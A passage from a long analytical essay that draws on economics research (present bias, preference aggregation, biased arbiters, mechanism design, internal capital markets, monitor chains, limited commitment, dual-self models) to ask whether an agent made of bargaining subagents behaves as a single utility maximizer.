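Spender's influence also shrinks fast under the plan. After ten days Saver's weight is about 357 times Spender's, and the arbiter in effect follows only Saver's preferences. Spender agreed to this on the first day because a treat ten days away was then worth only a thousandth of its full value to it. When the tenth day comes, Spender cares about it as much as it did about the first and would want to bargain again from equal weights, so the plan survives only because we have assumed perfect enforcement.

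The subagents' own choices don't settle whether the arbiter should keep its plan or keep its weights equal each morning, because each subagent is both time-consistent and time-invariant. Millner and Heal think time invariance is usually a poor requirement within one lasting group, though it may better describe decisions that pass from one generation to the next. The case for keeping the plan seems stronger for a composite agent whose subagents persist and have signed a deal. If new subagents replaced the old ones every day, it would be less clear why yesterday's deal should bind them.

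### Present bias in the laboratory

Jackson and Yariv (2014), in *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, tested how people combine the interests of others who differ in patience. Sixty people in Los Angeles each made 38 choices that set the payoffs of a group of three. The experimenters used tokens of three colours to imitate time. Blue tokens stood for money now and were worth one cent each to everyone. Red and grey tokens stood for later money and were worth less to members with lower discount factors. The choosers usually saw only the resulting values, but people chose similarly in extra sessions that showed the tokens.

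In one pair of choices, the first member's discount factor was 0.2, the second's was 0.9, and the third member received 80 whatever happened.

| Option | First member | Second member | Third member | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 105 now | 105 | 105 | 80 | 290 |
| 160 one period later | 32 | 144 | 80 | 256 |
| 105 one period later | 21 | 95 | 80 | 196 |
| 160 two periods later | 6 | 130 | 80 | 216 |

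More than a third of the choosers took the earlier payment in the first choice and the later one in the second, as someone who adds up the totals would. Someone who cared only about equality would have taken the earlier payment both times. Across several such pairs, three quarters of the choosers were present-biased and only one was consistent throughout. About a third acted as though they cared only about the total, and the rest also gave some weight to equality.

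These results support the claim that people who combine others' interests produce present-biased rankings, but they don't show that groups abandon their plans. Everyone made both choices in one sitting, and nobody had to keep an earlier promise to wait for a treat. In Millner and Heal's terms, the experiment tested stationarity. Someone who chose 105 now over 160 later, but chose to wait for the 160 when both payments were further off, could carry out both decisions without changing their mind.

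### Sharing something that can be divided

Saver and Spender had to share the same treat on the same day. If the arbiter can divide what they have between them, it can give more to Spender early and more to Saver later. Suppose they have ten hours a day to divide and value hours as Worker and Rester do. With equal starting weights, the efficient plan gives Saver 5 hours on the first day, 6.4 on the second, 7.6 on the third and 8.5 on the fourth, and gives Spender the rest.

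In *Aggregation of Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, Gollier and Zeckhauser (2005) study groups that share efficiently in this way. They find that the group's discount rate, the rate at which it marks down later benefits, is an average of its members' rates. Members who mind fluctuations in their consumption less get more weight in this average, because they are the ones who will postpone consumption. If people mind fluctuations less as they consume more, the group applies a lower rate to benefits further in the future. Patient members consume most of what arrives far in the future, so their rates have the most weight there.

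In one of Gollier and Zeckhauser's examples, two people who hardly mind fluctuations have discount rates of 20% and 5% a year, and the impatient one starts with four times the other's weight. The group's rate starts near 20% and eventually settles near 5%. It passes the midpoint, 12.5%, after a little over nine years, when the difference in discounting has cancelled the impatient member's fourfold advantage.

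Gollier and Zeckhauser recognize that a falling discount rate would tempt the group to revise its plan, so they assume that the members commit to the whole plan at the start. They also show that a group may become more patient as it grows richer, even though its starting weights stay the same. This happens if the patient members' tolerance for fluctuations rises faster with consumption than the impatient members' tolerance does. So a household that saves a larger share of its income after an inheritance hasn't necessarily given its more patient member a bigger say.

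### Telling a planned shift from drift

Differences in belief and differences in patience change the weights in the same way. Jackson and Yariv point out that discount factors treat moments in time much as probabilities treat possible events. If the subagents signed one efficient policy, each subagent's weight after t periods should be proportional to

starting weight × (discount factor)ᵗ × probability it gave to what has happened.

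A change in the weights is a planned shift if it follows this formula and drift if it doesn't. To tell them apart, we record the starting weights, discount factors and forecasts in advance, calculate what the ratio of weights should become, and compare it with the ratio that the arbiter's choices imply.

For example, suppose Worker has a discount factor of 0.9 a week, Rester has one of 0.5, and their forecasts for Saturday are 0.8 and 0.4 as before. After one week with rain, the ratio should be 1.8 × 2 = 3.6 to 1, so an arbiter that keeps to the deal gives Worker about 7.8 of the next ten hours. If it gives Worker nine, the ratio is 9 to 1, which the deal doesn't explain.

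We have to establish the subagents' forecasts before we see the weights shift. Otherwise we could explain any shift by inventing a suitable disagreement afterwards, and the formula would fit any behavior, as a utility function over whole histories does. We should likewise infer each subagent's discount factor from choices it makes alone, or from what it would accept in a separate trade.

Two further checks need less measurement. If every subagent gave an event the same probability, the event shouldn't change the weights, so if the arbiter starts to favour Worker after a coin lands heads, its weights have drifted. If the subagents treat the days as independent, the order of events shouldn't matter either, so a wet Saturday and a dry Sunday should leave the same ratio of weights as a dry Saturday and a wet Sunday. An arbiter that always favours whichever subagent was right most recently isn't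 carrying out the original deal. If the weights change because a subagent threatens to leave or starts to earn more, the change counts as planned only if the deal provided for that event.

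## Whether the arbiter has interests of its own

An arbiter's weights may stay the same for years and still be wrong, because the arbiter favours one subagent or wants something for itself. Worker and Rester agreed on equal weights, so a neutral arbiter gives each of them five of the ten hours. An arbiter that counts Worker's utility 1.5 times as much as Rester's uses weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and gives Worker six hours and Rester four. Its choices fit levels 1 to 4 as well as the neutral arbiter's do. Checking the choices for consistency would not reveal that Rester has lost an hour it was promised, because that depends on what the two subagents agreed.

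An arbiter that the subagents can sway causes a different problem. Suppose each subagent can spend one of the ten hours lobbying, and the arbiter raises a subagent's weight by half if it lobbies. The table lists Worker's hours first.

| | Rester doesn't lobby | Rester lobbies |
|---|---|---|
| Worker doesn't lobby | 5 and 5 | 3.6 and 5.4 |
| Worker lobbies | 5.4 and 3.6 | 4 and 4 |

Each subagent gets more hours by lobbying, whatever the other does. So both lobby, their efforts cancel out, and they end up with four hours each, though both would have preferred five. No function that increases with each subagent's hours could rank four hours each above five hours each, so the composite agent isn't maximizing any such function.

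The arbiter has done nothing inconsistent. When it chose, only eight hours were left, and it divided them evenly, as it would have after a two-hour errand. But an errand would have taken those two hours whatever the subagents did, whereas the composite agent itself spent them on lobbying. Someone who looks only at the arbiter's final choice will therefore miss the waste. To see it, they have to consider everything the composite agent could have done from the start of the week.

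### Keeping some power back

In reply to the merging argument, Ngo argues that subagents who don't trust a dictator will want to keep some control over later decisions, even if they give up some efficiency. They also have a reason to exaggerate their utilities, and a subagent's own choices may never reveal the exaggeration, because doubling a utility function leaves preferences unchanged.

A procedure is incentive-compatible if each subagent does best by following it honestly. Ngo's example is sharing a cake by having one person cut and the other choose. Suppose five of the ten hours are in the morning and five in the evening. Worker values a morning hour at 2 and an evening hour at 1, and Rester does the reverse. If Worker cuts, it can put 2.5 morning hours and 2.5 evening hours in each piece and guarantee itself 7.5, half of what it thinks all ten hours are worth. Rester also gets 7.5.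 Neither has to trust anyone, but giving Worker the mornings and Rester the evenings would give each of them 10.

The procedure isn't fully strategy-proof either. If Worker knows Rester's tastes, it can put all the mornings and just under 1¼ evening hours in one piece. Rester will still take the other piece, which is worth slightly more than 7.5 to it, and Worker will get a piece worth almost 11.25 to itself.

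Ngo lists other simple procedures. Each subagent could control one type of decision, the subagents could vote, or the composite agent could pick a subagent at random for each decision. Unlike a complete policy, these procedures work in situations nobody foresaw. For a more complex agent, he suggests a different procedure for each job. A prediction market would combine the subagents' beliefs, and an auction would choose among their plans. In the auction, subagents bid for the right to carry out their plans and the winner receives whatever reward follows, so no subagent has a reason to bid more than it expects to earn.

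For values, he favours random ballots, in which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the vote. If Bostonian and New Yorker have one vote each and vote for their own cities, each has an expected utility of 0.75. If both vote for Philadelphia, each gets 0.8, so they have a reason to compromise. In this case, an arbiter with equal weights would also choose Philadelphia. The weakness of random ballots is that a subagent can start from an extreme position to win concessions.

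Ngo accepts that a procedure like "I cut, you choose" has no beliefs or goals of its own. He hopes that bargaining over procedures would often lead to something like the combination above, and that one could read the market's prices as the agent's beliefs and the results of its votes as its goals. Nothing in this work yet shows that such goals would obey Independence.

### What honesty costs

Even a well-designed procedure can't always both avoid waste and get subagents to tell the truth. Suppose Rester owns Saturday evening. Keeping it is worth either 0 or 8 to Rester, and getting it is worth either 2 or 10 to Worker. All four combinations are equally likely, and each subagent knows only its own value. They can pay each other in weekday minutes, which both value equally. To avoid waste, Worker should get the evening unless it is worth 2 to Worker and 8 to Rester.

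If an arbiter always achieves this, a Worker who values the evening at 2 gets it half the time. That is worth 1 on average, so it will pay at most 1. A Worker who values the evening at 10 could pretend to value it at 2, get it half the time and keep at least 5 − 1 = 4. It will be honest only if that also leaves it at least 4 of the 10, so it will pay at most 6. Worker's payments therefore average no more than 3.5.

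Rester needs more than that. If it values the evening at 8 and gives it up half the time, it must receive at least 4 on average. If it values the evening at 0, it could get the same payment by claiming to value it at 8, so it must also receive at least 4, which leaves the arbiter half a point short. A fixed price of 9 avoids the shortfall, but then a Worker who values the evening at 2 never buys it, even when Rester values it at 0.

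Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that this difficulty is general. When a buyer's and a seller's possible values are spread over overlapping ranges, no procedure can make every worthwhile trade happen if taking part is voluntary, both sides must do best by being honest, and no outsider subsidizes the trade. John and David may likewise fail to sign a pizza deal that would benefit both if each has to guess how much the other likes anchovy.

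The theorem does not apply to an arbiter that can compel the subagents to take part. Such an arbiter could pay Rester an average of 3.5 whatever Rester reported, and every worthwhile trade would happen. But a Rester that values its Saturdays highly would then be half a point worse off than with no arbiter.

A neutral mediator can arrange an efficient buyout between two partners when their shares aren't too unequal. In *Delegated Contracting*, Thereze and Vaidya (2025) prove that no division of ownership allows an efficient buyout when one of the partners runs the process instead, offering the other a menu of contracts from a range that someone else has approved. This is because a partner who places a low value on the business would almost certainly have to sell, at a very low price, and prefers to walk away. Replacing a neutral arbiter with an interested one can therefore cause waste even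 when outsiders restrict what it may offer. However, Thereze and Vaidya also find that an interested party can allocate a contested item efficiently when everyone's outside option is worth zero.

### Arbiters that can't see what subagents need

Economists have applied the same reasoning to the brain. *The Brain as a Hierarchical Organization* (Brocas and Carrillo, 2008) models the brain as two systems, one of which sets rules for the other without having all of the other's information. When the two also differ in how far ahead they look, the rule-setting system allows more consumption only in return for more work. Suppose the other system cares only about today. If it could get a treat just by claiming that the treat would be especially good, it would claim so every day. Requiring work in return discourages it from making the claim when it isn't true.

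When the conflict arises because one system overvalues a tempting good, the best rule is instead a cap on consumption, which their 2006 working paper summarizes as "consume what you want, just don't abuse". Both rules serve the aims of the system that sets them, so this arbiter is a party to the conflict it settles.

*Resource allocation in the brain* (Alonso, Brocas and Carrillo, 2014) models a more neutral arbiter. A person does three tasks at once, each with its own brain system, and a coordinator divides a fixed supply of resources among the systems to maximize the sum of their performances. The coordinator has information about what the first system needs for a simple movement, such as lifting an object, but not about what the other two need for harder tasks, such as understanding speech. Each system's only objective is performance on its own task.

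Their formulas are easy to apply to the ten hours. Suppose Worker and Rester each need anything from 0 to 10 hours, with every amount equally likely, and a third subagent, Mover, is known to need all ten. Each subagent's loss is the square of its shortfall, and the losses count equally. The best rule guarantees Worker and Rester two hours each. Either can have more only if the other needs less than two. If Rester needs n hours, where n is less than two, Worker's cap is

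(10 − 2n)/3,

and Mover gets whatever is left. Worker's cap depends on Rester's needs and never on its own report, so exaggerating gains it nothing.

The arbiter can divide the hours without asking the agents how many they need, and without Worker or Rester knowing that the others exist. It can send out hours in a steady stream, a fifth to Worker, a fifth to Rester and the rest to Mover, and watch who stops using them. If Rester needs one hour, it stops halfway through the stream. From then on, a third of the hours go to Worker and two thirds to Mover, so Worker finishes with up to 2⅔ hours, which is its cap.

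Whether this arbiter has a single utility function depends on what counts as an option. Suppose Worker turns out to need one hour and Rester six. The rule gives Worker 1 hour, Rester 2⅔ and Mover 6⅓, for a total loss of about 24.6. An arbiter that knew the needs would give them 0, 3 and 7, for a loss of 19. Worker loses almost nothing by missing its last few minutes, so a fully informed arbiter would not satisfy Worker completely while the others go short, whatever fixed positive weights it used. An observer who knew everyone's needs might conclude that the arbiter is biased towards small requests.

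The arbiter maximizes an equally weighted sum, but it chooses only among rules under which no system gains by misreporting. Its choices fit level 4 only if the options are rules, not divisions of hours. In an example with the same proportions, Alonso and colleagues find that performance is about 20% worse than with full information, and about 60% worse if one system has absolute priority.

A poorly informed arbiter's weights may also seem to drift even though they haven't changed. If the arbiter learns from experience how demanding each task tends to be, a system that needed a lot last time gets a higher cap this time, at the others' expense. With full information, past needs would make no difference, so one way to distinguish learning from drift is to give the arbiter the current needs and check whether past needs still affect the caps.

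Alonso and colleagues connect this to experiments on task switching, in which people respond slowly and make more mistakes for a few rounds after an easy task becomes the hard one. The model fits that pattern, but other explanations could too. Alonso and colleagues also acknowledge that neuroscientists haven't settled what the supposed coordinator does or whether it occupies a single region.

### How a chief executive comes to favour the weak

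In a company with several divisions, headquarters acts as the arbiter and divides investment money among them. Researchers can observe some of the exchanges between headquarters and the divisions, which is rarely possible with the parts of a mind.

Scharfstein and Stein, in *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets* (2000), explain how such an arbiter may go wrong when it has interests of its own. Their model has two division managers, a chief executive and outside investors. In the first period each manager splits his time between productive work and what they call résumé-polishing, such as attending needless conferences, which improves his chances of a job elsewhere. In the second, the chief executive has to keep him from leaving. He gets a private benefit from running a productive division, so he stays if

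w + γθk(I) ≥ g(r).

Here w is his cash wage, θ is his division's productivity, k(I) measures what it produces from an investment of I, and γ is the small share of output that he enjoys as a private benefit. The right-hand side is the value of the outside job he can get after spending r on his résumé.

Managers of weak divisions polish their résumés more, because their productive work achieves less and they have less to look forward to if they stay. The chief executive can keep such a manager by paying him more or by giving his division extra capital. She maximizes

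φ[θ₁k(I₁) + θ₂k(I₂)] − w₁ − w₂,

where φ is her own small share of the benefit from output. She can spend on herself any cash that doesn't go on wages, so wages cost her their full amount, while lost output costs her only the fraction φ. Suppose extra capital for the weak division would save 1 in wages but reduce the firm's output by 5. If φ is 0.1, she loses 0.5 and saves 1, so she moves the capital. The investors would rather have paid the wage.

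The distortion requires one strong division and one weak one. The manager of a strong division is happy to stay, so the chief executive can take some of his capital without paying him for the loss. If both divisions are weak, the chief executive has to replace any capital she takes from a manager with cash, so she gains nothing by moving it. Both managers still waste time on their résumés, but the chief executive divides the capital efficiently.

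A fixed function describes the chief executive's own choices, so they are coherent. But managers like wages and she dislikes paying them, so her function isn't a positively weighted sum of theirs. She therefore fails level 4, as Cleo did. The managers lose time to their résumés, just as Worker and Rester lost two hours to lobbying.

Self-interest needn't have this effect. If wages were fixed and the chief executive cared only about her share of total output, say a tenth, she would put capital where it produced most, because maximizing a tenth of the total also maximizes the total. Stein (1997) makes a similar case for internal allocation in *Internal Capital Markets and the Competition for Corporate Resources*. As Scharfstein and Stein summarize his argument, a chief executive may want a larger company than the investors do, but for any given size she wants a valuable one. His model also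 implies that internal allocation may work better in companies that stay relatively focused. In support of internal allocation, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru found in 2014 that firms with several divisions were more resilient when outside capital markets were disrupted.

### What happened when the money arrived

For *Opening the Black Box*, Glaser, Lopez-de-Silanes and Sautner (2010) obtained five years of internal accounts from a multinational with more than 100,000 employees. They could compare what headquarters had approved for each of twenty business units with what the unit spent. They also built six indices of power and connections for the 43 managers who ran the units in that period, using the managers' careers, social networks and similarity to the chief executive, as well as a survey.

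The managers appear to have padded their requests, since units invested less than their approved budgets nearly 85% of the time. Ngo worries about this kind of misreporting, though caution about costs could explain some of the underspending.

During the five years, headquarters received eight large windfalls from selling stakes in other companies, mostly in unrelated lines of business. The average windfall was worth 53% of the firm's annual cash flow and more than two and a half times its annual capital spending. The units hadn't planned for this money. In quarters with a windfall, investment rates rose by about 40% on average, but managers with more power and better connections increased their investment about 40% more than their peers did.

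The windfalls make this better evidence than a comparison of budgets. A manager might be powerful because his unit has always had good prospects and a large budget. But the plan should already reflect those prospects, and the sale of a stake in an unrelated company doesn't improve them. Glaser and colleagues think approval was easier to get when the firm had plenty of cash and budgets weren't fully spent, especially for well-connected managers.

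*Opening the black box* (2013), the published version, reports that powerful managers overinvested and that their units performed worse afterwards. This counts against the possibility that they were better at using the money.

This is good evidence of bias in one company, but it doesn't show that the company lacked a utility function. An arbiter with fixed weights of 0.6 and 0.4 also gives Worker the larger part of any extra hours. To show that headquarters was inconsistent, a study would have to find that the same manager's influence changed for no agreed reason, or that the managers' networking took up time that all of them would rather have spent on something else.

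Evidence from companies gives some support to the idea that the arbiter's own incentives matter. *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets II* (Scharfstein, 1998) compared divisions of diversified conglomerates with independent firms in the same industries. Investment was more distorted where top managers owned only small stakes in the company. A third of the conglomerates had sold their unrelated divisions by 1994, and their investment then looked more like that of independent firms. But these conglomerates chose to break up, so they may have changed in other ways at the same time.

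### Who checks the arbiter

Anyone who monitors the arbiter must be monitored too. The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed arranging the monitors in a circle, in which B monitors A, C checks B's monitoring, and A checks C's. But neighbours in the circle can do each other favours. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, considers guardians who have no ethical motives and can bribe the guardian next to them to overlook an offence. He concludes that no one will guard the guardians if rewards and punishments are limited.

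Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, is more hopeful. He designs a contract that makes the monitor responsible for its own monitoring, even when its observations are private and take effort to make, and he works out exactly when such a contract can succeed. A familiar way to check a monitor is to plant a fault, as when an airport hides a fake weapon in a suitcase to see whether the screener finds it. A composite agent could similarly test its arbiter by occasionally submitting a claim it knows to be false. But someone has to plant the claim without the arbiter's knowledge, which is easier in a company than in a single mind.

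An outsider can also test for bias without watching the arbiter. If Worker and Rester have the same needs and agreed on equal weights, removing their names from their requests shouldn't change the division. If the division changes from six and four to five and five, the arbiter was responding to the names. To find out whether the arbiter wants something for itself, the outsider can change what it gains from an option without changing the subagents' utilities. Cleo's arbiter may keep her at home because it dislikes spending money. If a stranger pays for the ticket, neither Bostonian nor New Yorker likes the trip any more, so a neutral arbiter's choice wouldn't change.

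## How much of the deal the arbiter can enforce

A neutral arbiter with fixed weights can still fail to carry out the deal. Suppose Worker and Rester have agreed that Tuesday evenings belong to Worker, but the person spends some Tuesdays watching television. The arbiter's enforcement may have any of three gaps:

- *Silence*: the deal doesn't cover the situation, such as a Tuesday that is also a public holiday.
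- *Missed breaches*: Rester takes the evening and the arbiter doesn't notice.
- *Weak penalties*: the arbiter notices, but the penalty costs Rester less than it gained.

The argument that an arbiter turns many goals into one assumes that none of these gaps exists.

### Why deals leave situations out

Contracts are usually said to leave situations out because foreseeing them all and writing them down costs too much. In *More Is Less*, Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart doubt that this fully explains the gaps in contracts between people or companies. Few contracts in 2020 said what should happen in a pandemic. Everyone now knows that pandemics happen, and a lawyer could define one, but they know of no rush to add such clauses. Many contracts don't even specify a penalty for breach, though breaches are neither very rare nor hard to describe. Proposing a clause can reveal private information, since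 someone who suggests a low penalty may seem to be planning a breach. But this worry usually leads parties to distort a clause rather than omit it.

Their own explanation is that people can use a clause about one situation to support their claims in another. Suppose Worker and Rester have to divide ten hours in a week that the deal doesn't cover, and each feels entitled to six. Together they claim two hours more than they have. Now suppose the deal had given Worker eight hours before a deadline and Rester eight hours on holiday. If relatives come to stay that week, Worker may argue that the visit is like a deadline and Rester that it is like a holiday. Each then claims eight hours, and together they claim six more than they have. In the model, a party who gets less than it feels entitled to does its part less well, so the extra clauses can leave both worse off.

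It's hard to know whether parts of a single mind bear grudges like this. In households and companies, though, such grudges mean that careful subagents may leave gaps in the deal on purpose. When such a gap matters, they have to bargain again and may settle on new weights, as the couple might if a job turned up in Texas.

### When a breach pays

Suppose the arbiter catches half of Rester's breaches and imposes a penalty of 10 for each one it catches. The average penalty per breach is then 5. On an ordinary Tuesday, Rester would gain 3 by taking the evening, so it keeps to the deal. When a football match is on television, it would gain 8, so it breaks the deal. To prevent this, the arbiter would have to catch more than 80% of breaches or raise the penalty above 16.

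From outside, this looks like a change of taste. The person seems to like football better than work and work better than ordinary television. If Worker loses 9 units of utility by giving up an evening, a sum that counts Rester's utility twice as much as Worker's gives the same choices, because 2 × 3 for ordinary television is less than 9 and 2 × 8 for football is more. But the deal gave them equal weights, under which Worker should keep both evenings.

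We can tell the two explanations apart by changing the penalty and keeping the evening's options the same. If the penalty rises to 20 and the person works through the match, the earlier choice came from weak enforcement, because someone who preferred football to work would still watch it. The penalty has to fall on Rester alone. A fine from the person's bank account would make football more expensive for the whole person, and even a devoted fan might decide to work.

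We can sometimes rule out fixed weights without changing the penalty. Suppose that on the night before a deadline, Rester would gain 6 by taking the evening and Worker would lose 20. Rester takes it, because 6 is more than the penalty of 5. A weighted sum fits this choice only if Rester's utility counts more than 3.3 times as much as Worker's, but it keeps the person at work on an ordinary Tuesday only if Rester's counts less than 3 times as much. No fixed weights fit both choices, because Rester considers only its own gain and the penalty, while a weighted sum also includes Worker's loss.

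Weak enforcement can break Independence as well. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a power cut that would ruin the evening for both, and that claiming the evening counts as a breach whether or not the power fails. Rester's average gain from the match falls to 4, but the penalty still averages 5, so Rester lets Worker have the evening. Adding the same chance of a power cut to both options reverses the person's choice between football and work.

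A better penalty would solve these problems. If Rester's average penalty per breach, caught or not, equaled Worker's loss, Rester would take an evening only when it gained more than Worker lost, as an arbiter with equal weights would want. An arbiter that catches half the breaches would need a penalty of 18 on a normal Tuesday and 40 before a deadline, and the deal wouldn't need to mention football. But the arbiter would need to know how much each evening matters to Worker, and Worker has a reason to exaggerate.

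### Giving a subagent a reason to stay

If a subagent can walk away from the deal, the arbiter may have to offer it more to stay. Economists call such cases limited commitment.

Suppose Worker and Rester have two weeks of ten hours each to divide. Each values x hours at ln x and doesn't discount the second week. They start with equal weights, so each expects five hours a week. Then an exciting project arrives, and Worker could take nine hours in the first week by breaking the deal. The deal would then end, and in the second week Worker would get four useful hours and Rester three.

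Adding the logarithms of the hours ranks the options the same way as multiplying the hours, so we can compare products. Leaving gives Worker a product of 9 × 4 = 36 and staying gives it 5 × 5 = 25, so Worker will leave unless it gets more. Rester can keep Worker in the deal by giving it six hours each week, since 6 × 6 = 36.

Rester might prefer to give Worker extra hours only in the first week, while the project lasts, and return to five hours each in the second. But Worker would then need 7.2 hours in the first week to reach a product of 36 (7.2 × 5). Rester would have 2.8 hours and then 5, with a product of 14. If Worker gets six hours in both weeks, Rester has four in each, with a product of 16. The best deal that keeps Worker from leaving therefore raises Worker's weight from 0.5 to 0.6 and keeps it there in the second week, even though Worker is no longer tempted to leave by then.

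The new weight comes directly out of the algebra. Let x₁ and x₂ be Worker's hours in the two weeks. The arbiter maximizes the sum of both subagents' utilities on condition that Worker gets at least ln 36. The standard method puts a price μ on this condition and looks for the best x₁ and x₂ in

(1 + μ)(ln x₁ + ln x₂) + ln(10 − x₁) + ln(10 − x₂) − μ ln 36.

Worker's weight increases by μ. When μ is 0.5, the weights are 1.5 to 1, Worker gets six hours each week, and the condition is just met.

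*Recursive Contracts* (Marcet and Marimon, 2019) studies a general class of these problems. In ordinary planning problems, which obey the Bellman equation, the best plan from any point on depends only on the situation at that point. The equation fails here. An arbiter that started afresh in the second week would see ten hours and two subagents with equal weights, and would give each of them five. It has to remember that it promised Worker six. Marcet and Marimon replace the Bellman equation with a saddle-point equation, in which the arbiter's actions maximize an expression like the one above and the Lagrange multipliers minimize it. The past multipliers add up to a record of what the arbiter owes each subagent, which lets it continue the plan consistently.

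Someone who sees only how the hours are divided will see a five-five split in one quiet week and a six-four split in another. No single ranking of divisions explains both. The formula for planned shifts uses only patience and forecasts, so it would classify the change as drift. To recognize the change as part of the deal, we would also need to know which offers Worker had turned down.

### How long the new weights last

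In villages without formal insurance, households often help each other when someone has a bad year, though nobody can force them to. Ligon, Thomas and Worrall (2002), in *Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment*, work out the best arrangement that two such households can sustain. A household that breaks it loses all future help and may also suffer a direct penalty, such as disgrace in the village. In each situation, there is a range of weights on the two households' utilities at which both would rather stay. The weights carry over from the previous period unless they fall outside this range, in which case they move to its nearest end. When penalties are large enough, the weights never have to move.

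In one example, each of two households has a 10% chance of losing half its income in any period, and there are no direct penalties. If only one household loses income and the two share equally, the other gives up a quarter of its income. This immediately lowers its logarithmic utility by about 0.29, while the insurance raises it by only about 0.011 per period on average. The household will pay in full only if its discount factor is at least about 0.965. Below 0.855, even partial insurance is impossible.

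In the upper part of the range between these figures, the help resembles a loan. The lucky household gives less than it would under full insurance, and the unlucky one pays some of it back whenever their incomes are equal. But if the lender then has bad luck while the borrower doesn't, the old debt no longer matters, and the lender becomes the borrower. Ligon and colleagues show that, in general, once a household is on the point of leaving, the rest of the arrangement depends only on the present situation. The new weights then last until one of the households is again tempted to leave.

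The same condition can rule out equal sharing. In an example from Kocherlakota (1993), *Efficient Bilateral Risk Sharing without Commitment*, a fair coin decides which of two people receives all of each period's income. Each values a share x at √x and has a discount factor of 0.5. Sharing equally forever is worth 0.71/(1 − 0.5) = 1.41 to the lucky person. Keeping everything now and never sharing again is worth 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, so the lucky person won't share equally.

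They can still share unequally. If whoever is lucky keeps 64% and gives the other person 36%, the lucky person gets √0.64 = 0.8 now and expects an average of 0.7 in every later period, for a total of exactly 1.5. The lucky person's weight is then 4/3 of the other's, and the weights swap whenever the other person becomes the lucky one. They could share equally if the discount factor were above about 0.59.

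Kocherlakota (1996), in *Implications of Efficient Risk Sharing without Commitment*, shows that patience determines whether the parties' weights ever stop moving. If the parties are patient enough, the best arrangement eventually becomes full sharing, and from then on the weights stay fixed and the pair fits level 4. Otherwise, sharing remains imperfect and the weights keep responding to luck. A composite agent that looks erratic early on may therefore become a single utility maximizer later, without any improvement in its arbiter.

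### Losing a coin toss

Ngo objected that if Alice and Bob toss a coin for ten cakes, the loser has a reason to renege. The strength of that reason depends on what the loser can get by leaving. Suppose each would end up with four cakes if the deal broke down, and the penalty for reneging is equivalent to losing three cakes on average. A loser who gets no cakes would gain one by reneging, so the arbiter needs to leave the loser one cake. A toss between nine cakes and one still gives both an expected five. Even with no penalty, they could toss for six cakes and four. Weak enforcement lowers the stakes here without reducing the deal's expected value for either person, because each additional cake is worth the same to them.

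It also matters whether they toss once or repeatedly. If one toss decides who gets all the cakes on every future day, no later toss can make up for losing. If they toss every day for that day's ten cakes, the loser gets nothing today but can expect five a day from tomorrow, while leaving gives four a day starting today. With no penalty for leaving, the loser will stay if the discount factor is at least 0.8. A patient loser may therefore accept the result of a daily toss but not of a single toss for everything.

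The proposal to build a merged agent for whoever wins relies on the single large coin toss. It works only if the loser cannot leave once the agent exists, and secure joint construction is meant to guarantee this.

### What it costs to make a deal

A deal can take more effort to work out than it is worth, even if everyone would keep it. John and David's randomized pizza deal is worth only 1/36 of a point per dinner to each of them. If working out the probabilities is more trouble to John than that, he won't bother, and the pair will keep its incomplete preferences. If the same deal covers a hundred dinners, it brings him about 2.8 points and may be worth the effort. We should therefore expect subagents to make deals about choices that come up often, but not about rare ones.

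A subagent may also dislike how a deal works. If David hates letting dice decide his dinner, the randomized deal could be worse for him than no deal. Once we count that dislike, John and David may lose nothing by keeping their vetoes, and the argument that they have an incentive to become a single utility maximizer no longer applies.

### When a divided self still maximizes one thing

An agent can sometimes act as one maximizer even when its control is imperfect. Fudenberg and Levine's *A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control* (2006) describes a person as a patient long-run self and a series of short-run selves, each of which cares only about the present. At every moment, the long-run self can change what the short-run self wants, at some loss of utility, and the short-run self then acts. The long-run self can't commit in advance to how much control it will use later.

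Fudenberg and Levine prove that, under some technical assumptions, the outcome of this game is the same as if one agent maximized

Σ δᵗ⁻¹ [u(yₜ, aₜ) − C(yₜ, aₜ)],

where δ is the discount factor, yₜ is the situation at time t, aₜ is the action, u is the utility it brings at that moment, and C is the cheapest way of getting the short-run self to take it. This is a powerful reply to the view that imperfect control rules out a single goal, because the person gives in to temptation and still maximizes something.

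What that something is depends on the cost. Suppose the person can choose among three desserts, whose later benefits already include discounting:

| Dessert | Pleasure now | Later benefit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Biscuit | 3 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| Cake | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Suppose first that self-control reduces the person's utility by 0.4 for each point of present pleasure given up. Choosing fruit when cake is available then reduces utility by 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. This leaves 5.8, compared with 5 for cake, so the person still prefers fruit. From any menu, the person chooses the dessert with the highest score, which is its total plus 0.4 times its present pleasure. The scores are 7.8 for fruit, 7.7 for the biscuit and 7 for cake. Each score is a weighted sum of what the long-run and short-run selves want, so choices among desserts fit levels 1 to 4.

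Now suppose that resisting temptation reduces an option's value by a third of the square of the pleasure given up, so large temptations are disproportionately hard to resist. When only fruit and a biscuit are available, fruit is worth 7 − 0.33 = 6.67 and the biscuit 6.5, so the person takes the fruit. Adding cake, which is worth 5, reduces the value of fruit to 7 − 3 = 4 and the biscuit to 6.5 − 1.33 = 5.17, so the person takes the biscuit. No ranking of desserts can explain this switch, because an option the person doesn't take has changed the choice between the other two.

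Independence fails too. If the menu is just fruit and cake, the person takes the cake, by 5 to 4. If there is a 50% chance that dessert won't arrive, the person resists only half as much expected pleasure. Fruit is then worth 3.5 − 0.75 = 2.75 and cake 2.5, so they order fruit. The person still maximizes one function, but it depends on the whole menu as well as the dessert. Fudenberg and Levine think costs that rise this way are more realistic, partly because experiments have found that people with more on their minds find temptation harder to resist.

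Their result also requires that the long-run self be able to bring about any action if it accepts some loss. An arbiter that can't stop a particular breach, however much it gives up, doesn't meet this condition. The result doesn't show that a deal has unified the selves either, because the long-run self makes no bargain with the others. It pursues its own aims and accepts whatever loss control requires, so it is an arbiter with an interest in the outcome.

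### Choosing the menu in advance

People sometimes avoid temptation by limiting their options, for example by not buying cake. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer developed a theory in 2001 of how people rank menus before they choose from them. The value of a menu is

the highest u + v on the menu − the highest v on the menu,

where u measures how good an option is for someone who can commit to it beforehand, and v measures how tempting it is.

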